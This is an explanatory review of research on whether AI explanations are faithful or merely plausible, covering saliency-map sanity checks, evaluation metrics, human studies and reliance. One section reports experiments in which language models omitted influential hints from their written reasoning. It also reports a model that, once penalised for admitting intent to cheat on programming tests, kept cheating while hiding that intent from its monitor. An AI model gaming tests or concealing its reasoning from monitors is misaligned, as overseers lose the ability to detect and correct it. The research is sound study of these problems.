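Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of the second row with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge will act on it.

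An unfaithful explanation can even be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights would not reflect how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. This is right for models that nobody understands, but a researcher who builds a small model with a known rule can check an explanation against that rule.

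### Why faithfulness is hard to define

Most definitions of faithfulness refer to the model's "reasoning", but researchers have not agreed on how to compare the reasoning of two models. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions that researchers use instead, all of which fail for simple models.

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. J × D and Z × D give every real applicant the same score but use different fields. If a researcher compared the models only on real applicants, this assumption would condemn a method for correctly reporting the difference.
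- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Take the model that returns the smaller of two inputs. For the inputs 1 and 1.01 it returns the first, and for 1.01 and 1 it returns the second. The inputs are close and the output is 1 both times, but a faithful account of which input set the output has to change.
- Different parts of the input contribute independently. In J × D, having a job makes a difference only to people without debt.

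Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and finding such an input shows very little. They would prefer to measure whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, published two years later, supports this view.

### Actual reasons and good reasons

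An explanation, in the sense used so far, gives the reasons that produced a decision. A justification gives good reasons for the decision, whether or not they played any part in it. Freiesleben and König take this distinction from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who points out that the two often differ in explainable AI. For example, the missing phone contract explains the rejection but is a bad reason for it. The missing job would be a good reason, but it played no part in the decision.

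A justification also differs from a plausible explanation, because people can find bad reasons convincing. A loan officer might accept that an applicant's neighbourhood makes default likely, even when refusing a loan for that reason would be unfair.

Freiesleben and König accuse part of the field of fitting its methods to human intuition. In some papers, they argue, a heatmap highlights the parts of an object that a person would look at, and readers are supposed to conclude they can trust the model. They call this a category mistake, because explanations are meant to make a model more transparent, not to persuade people that it is good. As extreme cases, they cite "explainers" that have no access to the model beyond the single prediction, and evaluations based only on which explanations people prefer.

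Their objection becomes stronger because a strange-looking explanation can mean that either the model or the explanation method is faulty. A researcher who assumes the method is at fault and adjusts it until its output looks right will also remove the evidence of faulty models.

Lipton observed that people often give only justifications for their own decisions. Freiesleben and König agree but see no reason to accept the same from explanation methods, because researchers can aim for a higher standard.

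Justifications still have some value. Chaszczewicz cites a survey by Tonekaboni and colleagues in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". If software highlights a shadow on a scan and the radiologist confirms that it is a tumour, that diagnosis is well supported whatever the software relied on. But this gives the radiologist no reason to trust the software with the next patient, for whom it may be relying on a mark left by the scanner.

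### Randomising the network

If plausibility is no guide to faithfulness, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation looks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, the test on random networks mentioned earlier. Its reasoning is that a heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when the network is replaced by a random one that has learned nothing.

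In the first of two checks, they replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no trained parameters remained. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can do no better than guessing on new images. The networks included Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

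| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradients, Grad-CAM | Passed: the maps changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Failed: the maps barely changed when the parameters were random |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Mixed: the signs changed, but the picture still looked much the same |

Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps look crisp, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using a model.

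The results are mixed because, with a black baseline, both methods multiply by the pixel's value. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape therefore appears in the map even if the gradients are random. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness could mistake the map from a network that had learned nothing for a sensible explanation.

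### Disputes over the test

Three years later, Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had influenced the results. When an image contains only a digit, a trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one may too because there is nothing else to respond to. Similar maps from the two networks could then both be correct.

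Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test. It also passed when networks had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. The evidence is thin, consisting of example maps for two methods, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully designed version of the test would be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

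Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. A common score for the similarity of two maps, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as a pass. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of large networks look a lot like noise, so part of their success in the test may have come from this.

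Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map will leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. In one of these, ResNet-34, the outputs after randomising a layer still correlated with the original outputs.

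This second argument does not cover the last stage of Adebayo and colleagues' test, in which every layer is random and guided backpropagation also failed. Binder and colleagues have other evidence for guided backpropagation. When they covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation predicted the effect better than gradients did. Several of these researchers helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the result. An edge detector might also do fairly well on this test, since blurring the outlined object is likely to change the output.

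### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since revised the test and now expect less of it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two new versions, one that averages out noise and one that avoids comparing maps for similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the original layer-by-layer test on its new method but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Given Yona and Greenfeld's work, the checks are necessary only on tasks where a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps.

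In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain scans, heatmaps for tumour classifiers passed a randomisation test but matched experts' outlines of the tumours poorly. The heatmaps changed greatly when the networks' deeper layers were randomised, with rank correlations of 0.19 or less, so they depended on what the networks had learned. Passing the test still gave a doctor no assurance that the networks had learned to look at tumours.

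The idea behind the test has spread well beyond heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

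The paper repeats the joke with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its parameters with random numbers. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal numbers still correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but it would not remove a second finding, that a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers) could predict the sentiment better than chance. The probe could do this because a random network still passes on some information about the words it receives. The paper therefore recommends comparing every result with that of a random network of the same design. For probes, it reports that this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

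The features that sparse autoencoders find raise the same difficulty. Researchers often score them by having a language model describe each feature and checking how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores could be similar for trained and random networks. A random network's features may reflect real structure in the input text, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned anything.

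### The reasoning that language models write

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text is very plausible because it reads like a person thinking. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train these models in ways that favour plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of such explanations also measure plausibility.

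Nobody can check a model's written explanation against its whole computation, so researchers check whether the explanation mentions something they know influenced the answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

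Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote fluent arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

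In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. The team used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer in the question's metadata. Chua and Evans ran a similar test the same year, with cues such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options.

| Experiment | Model | How often the text mentioned the hint, when it changed the answer |
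|---|---|---|
| Turpin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 | 1 in 426 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek V3, not a reasoning model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek R1 | 59% |

Reasoning models mentioned the hint more often than the others but still left it out much of the time. DeepSeek R1's two scores differ by 20 points, so the rate depends on the hints and questions as well as the model. These models are now old, so their rates should not be applied to current ones.

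A rate of 25% means that the model's text usually left out one particular influence in tests that researchers had designed to sway its answers. It doesn't mean that three quarters of what the model writes is false.

In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a separate argument each time. The researchers put the rate of such after-the-fact arguments at 13% for GPT-4o mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The last two are the models that often failed to mention hints, so a model can be consistent on ordinary questions and still omit an influence it doesn't need to write down.

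### Why the text is still evidence

The defence of stated reasoning starts from the fact that a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text. Most people need to write down intermediate results to multiply two long numbers. A model with a long enough problem also needs to write out its steps, and it can use that text as working memory. But a hint that points to option C needs no working memory, so the model can use it in a single step and leave no trace of it in the text.

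On this view, the hint experiments tested the easiest things to leave out. The evaluation organisation METR repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took a long calculation to decode, and found that models that used the hints almost always showed the calculation. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year. They distinguish text that rationalises an answer from text that the model needs to compute it, and found that models struggled to hide the second kind from a monitor.

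Stated reasoning has also exposed real misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another's reasoning during training on programming tasks. The monitor detected cheating, such as code written only to pass the tests, much more often than a monitor given only the model's actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down, so its reasoning was no longer good evidence of what it was doing. Because training can have this effect, a large group of researchers from several companies and institutes, led by Korbak, called this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity in 2025.

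The two sets of results are compatible because the text can affect the answer without mentioning everything else that does. The answer may depend on a calculation in the text and also on a hint, a stereotype or a habit from training that the text omits. An investigator therefore learns much more from an admission of cheating than from reasoning that shows no sign of it, particularly if the task was easy enough to do without written reasoning.

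Plausible explanations can also be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by altering models' internal numbers and found that it rose with plausibility, as scored by GPT-4o, though the sample was small. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) likewise suggests that a method can score well on both. But specialised training may produce explanations that are plausible without being faithful. On medical questions, *LExT* (2025) found that the general models Llama and Gemma did comparatively well on both measures, while two models adapted for medicine, MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral, gave highly plausible explanations with low faithfulness.

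### When the explainer has something to gain

The explanations discussed so far misled people by accident, but whoever supplies an explanation can also select or shape it to mislead deliberately.

People may be easy to persuade. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, asked 50 people to choose routes on a map, then showed them an AI agent's recommendation with an essentially meaningless explanation and let them choose again. Of the 50, 44 (88%) changed their minds at least once. The rate per recommendation was much lower, from 15% to a little over 43% depending on the agent. A recommendation in a plain table, with no explanation, still changed minds 10.7% of the time. Little was at stake for the participants, so the results are better evidence about casual choices than about decisions on a loan or a diagnosis.

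In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou use Bordt and colleagues' distinction between cooperative and adversarial contexts. When a company's data scientists debug their own model, everybody wants to find the fault, and having several explanations helps. When a rejected applicant suspects discrimination, the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't reveal it. Goethals and colleagues note that such an explanation can be technically correct, so a test of faithfulness would not detect the problem.

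Two parties can have shared interests in one situation and opposing interests in another. A lender that wants more good borrowers has good reason to give an applicant sound advice on how to qualify next time, but much less reason to help the same applicant with a complaint against it. The applicant can reasonably rely on the lender's explanation when preparing to reapply, but in a complaint that explanation comes from the opposing party.

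A complaint therefore needs evidence that the lender does not control. An independent auditor could run the model on altered applications, compare how often it wrongly rejects different groups, and choose the explanation method and its settings. Goethals and colleagues mention a suggestion that applicants might benefit from receiving several explanations instead of one, which would help more if someone other than the lender chose the explanations.

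An explainer's interests can conflict with the user's even when nobody intends to deceive. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and argues that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue. If developers reward a model for convincing explanations, they are not training it to help users judge whether they should be convinced. A hospital or court that relies on such explanations would need to know what the developer rewarded during training, which it cannot learn from the explanations themselves.

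## What counts as evidence that an explanation is good

A hospital choosing between two heatmap methods could compare the maps with outlines drawn by experts, look up the methods' scores on a benchmark, or test whether doctors make better decisions with the maps. Which maps its doctors find more convincing is not a reliable basis for the choice. Each of the three kinds of evidence supports only some claims about an explanation.

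### Experts' outlines

Suppose a model correctly reports a tumour on a scan, but the heatmap highlights an area outside the radiologist's outline of the tumour. There are three possible reasons:

- The method is at fault. The model relied on the tumour, but the map fails to show it.
- The model is at fault. It relied on a mark left by the scanner, and the map correctly shows this.
- Nothing is at fault. The model relied on swelling beside the tumour, which is also good evidence of it.

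Biecek and Samek give the last two possibilities as reasons not to treat an outline as the "true explanation". They add that for some problems nobody can draw an outline. For example, no single region of a face shows how old a person is.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a faulty method applied to a faulty model can produce a sensible-looking map. For example, a method that highlights any bright patch would find the tumour even if the model had relied on the scanner's mark. Someone who judges a map by eye can therefore be wrong about the model whether the map looks right or wrong.

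### The chest X-ray comparison

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta and colleagues, made a large-scale comparison between heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, and radiologists' outlines of the findings on chest X-rays. The researchers also had other radiologists outline the same findings, to see how closely people would agree.

Studies with these outlines usually report two scores. The hit rate is the share of maps whose most strongly highlighted point falls inside the outline. Intersection over union is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. If an outline covers 100 pixels, a map highlights 150 and they share 60, the score is 60/190, or about 0.32.

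All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, and Grad-CAM's maps were more accurate when the model was more confident.

The result for small findings suggests that the method was partly at fault, because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. The result for confidence fits another explanation, that the model sometimes hadn't located the finding and the map reflected that. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. The radiologists also outlined the whole finding, which a model may not need. If a model recognises an enlarged heart from half of its outline, a perfectly faithful map would highlight that half and score only 0.5.

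How much it matters when a heat map misses the outlined finding depends on what the map is for. If a hospital wants maps that show doctors where the finding is, a miss counts against the map whatever caused it. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes another use, in which doctors check whether the model is focusing on irrelevant parts of the image. For that use, a map that departs from the outline may be correctly showing where the model is focusing.

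Later researchers have also used the outlines, which are available as a dataset called CheXlocalize. *MedicalPatchNet* uses them to compare Grad-CAM and two related methods with a network designed to show how each patch of an image contributes to its prediction. If a map is part of the network's own calculation, a mismatch with the outlines can't come from a separate explanation method, so it must come from the model's behaviour or a second valid reason for the prediction.

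### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can remove some of the ambiguity by designing an artificial task, so that they know which features matter. Biecek and Samek accept checking explanations against known answers in such highly controlled settings. They cite a 2022 benchmark by Arras and colleagues, in which networks answer questions about computer-generated scenes.

The answer key is most reliable when the researcher writes the model by hand. Someone who writes the formula J × D knows that it uses the job and debt fields and ignores the phone contract, Z. The answer key is less reliable when the researcher makes up the data and trains a model on them. If the data follow J × D but Z always equals J, the trained model may compute Z × D instead, and a method that correctly identifies the phone contract would be marked wrong. The graph networks that solved their task without the planted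 pattern raised the same problem. A researcher can check for it by changing J and Z separately in the trained model and seeing which one changes the output.

Even a hand-written model doesn't provide correct answers for testing every explanation method. If the model's formula is J × D, Shapley values that respect correlations would fail the test for giving Z a nonzero score, even though they aren't meant to show which fields the formula uses.

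A user therefore learns more from a method's failure on such a task than from its success. A method that highlights Z when the model is a hand-written J × D shouldn't be used to find out which fields a model uses. A method that succeeds has been shown to work only on small models with simple rules, and it may not work on a network with thousands of correlated inputs. When Carmichael and Scheirer tested methods on artificial models, every method got worse as features and interactions were added.

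### Deletion scores

Many benchmarks test an explanation against the model's own output instead of an answer key. In a deletion test, the evaluator deletes features in order of their importance scores, highest first, replacing each with a reference value such as zero or a grey patch. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. A common score is the average output across the deletions, and lower is better.

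For the earlier model 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 6, gradients rank a first and gradient × input ranks b first. The table shows the model's outputs as the features are removed, for two choices of replacement values.

| Replacement values | a deleted first | b deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 9 → 6 → 0, average 5 | 9 → 3 → 0, average 4 |
| a = −1, b = 5 | 9 → 3 → 2, average 4.7 | 9 → 8 → 2, average 6.3 |

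For the same model and case, gradient × input does better than gradients with the first pair of replacement values but worse with the second.

In a model that adds up one term per feature, deleting a feature lowers the output by exactly that feature's contribution relative to the replacement value, so the average output is lowest when the features with the largest contributions are deleted first. Integrated gradients and Shapley values compute these same contributions if their baseline equals the replacement values, so no other ranking can beat them on this test. They do well because the test and the methods define importance the same way. The result is useful to someone who wants that definition, but it isn't independent evidence that the methods are better. Han and colleagues' experiment showed a similar dependence on the replacement values, since the best methods changed when noise replaced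 zeros.

Deletion, like breaking correlations, also creates inputs that the model never saw in training. Under the earlier formula J × D + 4J(1 − Z), deleting a successful applicant's phone contract would raise the score from 1 to 5.

Hooker and colleagues tried to fix this in 2019 with a test called ROAR. They deleted the top-ranked features from the training data as well, trained a new model, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Elangovan and Ting report that many popular methods did no better on this test than a random ranking. But the new model isn't the one the method explained. If a lender's model uses Z × D and the evaluator deletes Z, retraining can produce J × D, which is just as accurate, so an explanation that correctly named the phone contract would get a poor mark.

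### Forty-one groups of metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed the metrics that researchers can compute without asking people. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. They also listed seven qualities the metrics are supposed to measure: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

An explanation method can do well on several of these criteria and still reveal very little about the model. Suppose a program tells every applicant that income was the only factor. The explanation is short, similar applicants get similar explanations, and it takes no time to compute. The program would therefore do very well on parsimony, continuity and efficiency for any model, including one that ignores income.

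Different metrics often favour different methods. Elangovan and Ting cite LATEC, a 2024 benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, in which conflicts between metrics made the rankings unreliable. They also cite Duan and colleagues, who found that the ranking of eight methods changed with the network, dataset and evaluation setting. Some conflict is expected, since a method can be faithful without being stable or brief. It becomes a problem when someone averages the scores to find an overall winner, because the winner then depends on how many metrics of each kind were included.

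Freiesleben and König complain that researchers define a formal property, optimise their method for it, and then compare it with methods built for other purposes. They call the resulting benchmarks "advertisement space". They think the field could either replace benchmarks with more qualitative evaluation or define each benchmark by a purpose, so that the right answer is whatever serves that purpose. The second option is more promising, but it usually means testing with people.

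### How many papers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of research papers and found 18,254 whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Of these, 253 also contained phrases suggesting that people had evaluated something. The researchers read those 253 papers, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 included a human study, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

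This figure is almost certainly too low. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" followed by one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that reported a "user study" and used none of the other phrases. It would also have missed studies mentioned only in the body of a paper. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Other surveys have found higher figures, including 11% in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of machine-learning conferences and one in five in Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers. Papers that test with people are still a minority in all three surveys.

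The problems in the 128 papers that did have a human study are more worrying. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Some had only two or three experts, and many recruited college students to stand in for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Many either asked little more than whether participants thought a method was explainable or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. More studies of this kind would raise the percentage of papers with human studies without improving the evidence much.

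### Which claims need a human study

Freiesleben and König oppose a user study in every paper for different reasons than Biecek and Samek do. Freiesleben and König distinguish what counts as an explanation from which explanation is good for a particular person. They think philosophy and mathematics can answer the first question, and only studies with people can answer the second. They add that there are infinitely many possible explanations, so researchers need some theory to decide which are worth testing.

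Biecek and Samek worry that if reviewers demand tests with a wide range of users, advanced methods for developers that only a specialist would use will become hard to publish. Testing a tool with the wrong people can also mislead, as when inexperienced medical students evaluate one meant for expert radiologists.

Suh and colleagues call human testing "the gold standard" and compare an untested explanation method to a drug sold without clinical trials. The comparison supports testing a method before a hospital relies on it, but not a trial in every paper, since drug researchers publish a great deal of laboratory work before anyone takes the drug. Suh and colleagues also accept that work on scientific discovery may not need broad human testing, because experts can check the discovered principles directly, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

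Freiesleben and König quote a principle from Doshi-Velez and Kim that settles most cases: "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." The table applies this principle to some common claims.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Human study needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The software estimates Shapley values accurately | Comparison with exact values on small models | No |
| The method shows which fields the model reads | Hand-written models, and changing fields one at a time | No |
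| Applicants understand why the lender rejected them | Questions that test applicants' understanding | Yes |
| Developers find more faults with the tool | A count of planted faults found with and without it | Yes, with developers |
| Doctors make better decisions with the maps | Doctors' decisions with and without maps, on both right and wrong predictions | Yes, with doctors |

The fourth row limits Biecek and Samek's exemption. They say a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, so a benefit to developers should be measured with developers.

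### Trust and reliance

Human studies often measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Trust is an attitude, and it is warranted if the system deserves it. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. It is appropriate if people follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The correlation doesn't establish that the trust was warranted, and they argue that researchers should aim for trustworthiness instead of immediate trust.

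Stated attitudes also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on an AI system were more likely to follow its recommendations, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. Reported reliance tended to be higher among people who used the AI's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence.

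An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 75 of them right, and a person who can't tell which are right follows 60% of each kind. The person correctly follows 45 good recommendations and correctly overrides 10 bad ones, so 55 decisions are right. If an explanation persuades the person to follow 80% of all recommendations, the total rises to 60 + 5 = 65, but the person catches only half as many of the system's errors as before. Readers can see this only if an experiment reports results for right and wrong advice separately.

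### What recent experiments found

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement did not make its advice more likely to be correct.

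Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. The written explanations improved accuracy, but Mishra and colleagues conclude that this was also because participants followed the advice more often, not because they could tell good advice from bad.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added. Of the changes of mind that the explanations prompted, 69% were right and 31% were wrong, which is consistent with a small gain if such changes were rare. In another study in the same review, 97 participants from several medical specialties gave Grad-CAM high marks for understandability and trust, but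 such ratings are not evidence of better diagnoses.

A study of genetic diagnosis from photographs of faces, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, is more encouraging. When the AI's prediction was correct, participants' confidence rose by 0.296 without explanations and 0.409 with them. When it was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.056 without explanations and 0.154 with them. Helpful explanations should produce this pattern, but the standard errors were large and the effect on accuracy was similar in the two groups.

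Other information may help more than explanations do. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly changed how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, but showing the AI's confidence did. Explanations can still help, though they often don't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found cases of over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring.

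People can follow bad advice even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the ratings were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect was far smaller in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where wrong advice lowered dermatologists' accuracy by 7 points and right advice raised it by 3. Because the effect varies so much between tasks, an experiment on explanations needs a comparison group that gets only the advice, so that researchers can tell whether the explanation or the advice misled people.

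### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only small samples by hand. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it if scores are normally distributed. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. They had found a similar pattern in 2024 with mostly non-generative systems (a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23).

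The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). An earlier meta-analysis, cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that explanations added nothing to the benefit of the AI's prediction. The two analyses made different comparisons, which may be why their results seem to conflict. The earlier one measured what an explanation adds to a prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and they warn that the association may not be causal.

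If an AI system is better than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their results, so explanations could also produce the larger gain in this way. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the benefit of working with AI was concentrated in those cases. Their finding is therefore compatible with explanations that persuade people without helping them spot errors.

Most earlier experiments had similar results. Mishra and colleagues summarise several in which explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was good or bad. They also describe some exceptions, including one in which inconsistencies within an explanation led people to rely less on incorrect answers specifically. Other work found that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim for themselves than on whether they get an explanation. A reader can check a cited passage by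 looking it up, but a heatmap gives a doctor little to check if the doctor can't tell whether the highlighted shadow is a tumour.

### Where an explanation can fail

When an explanation doesn't help people in an experiment, the cause may be the model, the explanation method or the person reading the explanation. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on such failures in *Why do explanations fail?* and divided them into system failures and user failures. The examples in the table come from the lending case.

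| Source | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading: the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful | The lender cites the applicant's lack of a job, but the model is Z × D |
| System | Competing: parts of one answer conflict | One suggested change is a longer loan, another a shorter one |
| System | Unstable: similar cases get different explanations | Two nearly identical applicants receive different reasons |
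| System | Incompatible: different methods conflict | LIME and SHAP name different main reasons |
| User | Mismatched: the answer has the wrong form | The applicant wants to know what to change and gets a list of scores |
| User | Counterintuitive: the content contradicts what an expert believes | A loan officer refuses to believe that a phone contract mattered |
| User | Biased inference: the reader draws a wrong conclusion from a sound explanation | An applicant believes the longer of two explanations because it is longer |

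Bove and colleagues note that explanations can be counterintuitive, incompatible or unstable and still be faithful, so someone who mistakes the cause of these traits may fix the wrong part. For example, some researchers respond to unstable explanations by training a smoother model, but Bove and colleagues find it odd to change a model to suit a method meant to describe it.

They recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without recruiting participants. They call this a purely technical task, but deletion scores depend heavily on the choice of replacement values. They also consider gradient-based methods faithful by design, but these methods are faithful only to the quantity that their formula defines.

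The recommended order is still right. A lender that tests its explanations only on applicants could find that applicants understand every word, even though the explanations describe a rule the model doesn't follow.

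## Whether simple models remove the need for explanation methods

A lender that uses Z × D doesn't need an explanation method to find out that its decisions depend on phone contracts, because anyone who reads the formula can see it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

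1. A separate account of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and a wrong account of a high-stakes decision can do serious harm.
2. For many high-stakes tasks, a model simple enough to read predicts about as well as a black box.
3. Organisations should therefore use the simple model.

She makes the second premise mainly about tabular data, which come in rows and columns with meaningful headings such as income or age.

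### Whether an explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched everything a model computes would be equivalent to that model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black-box model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race, since race is correlated with fields that it does use. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

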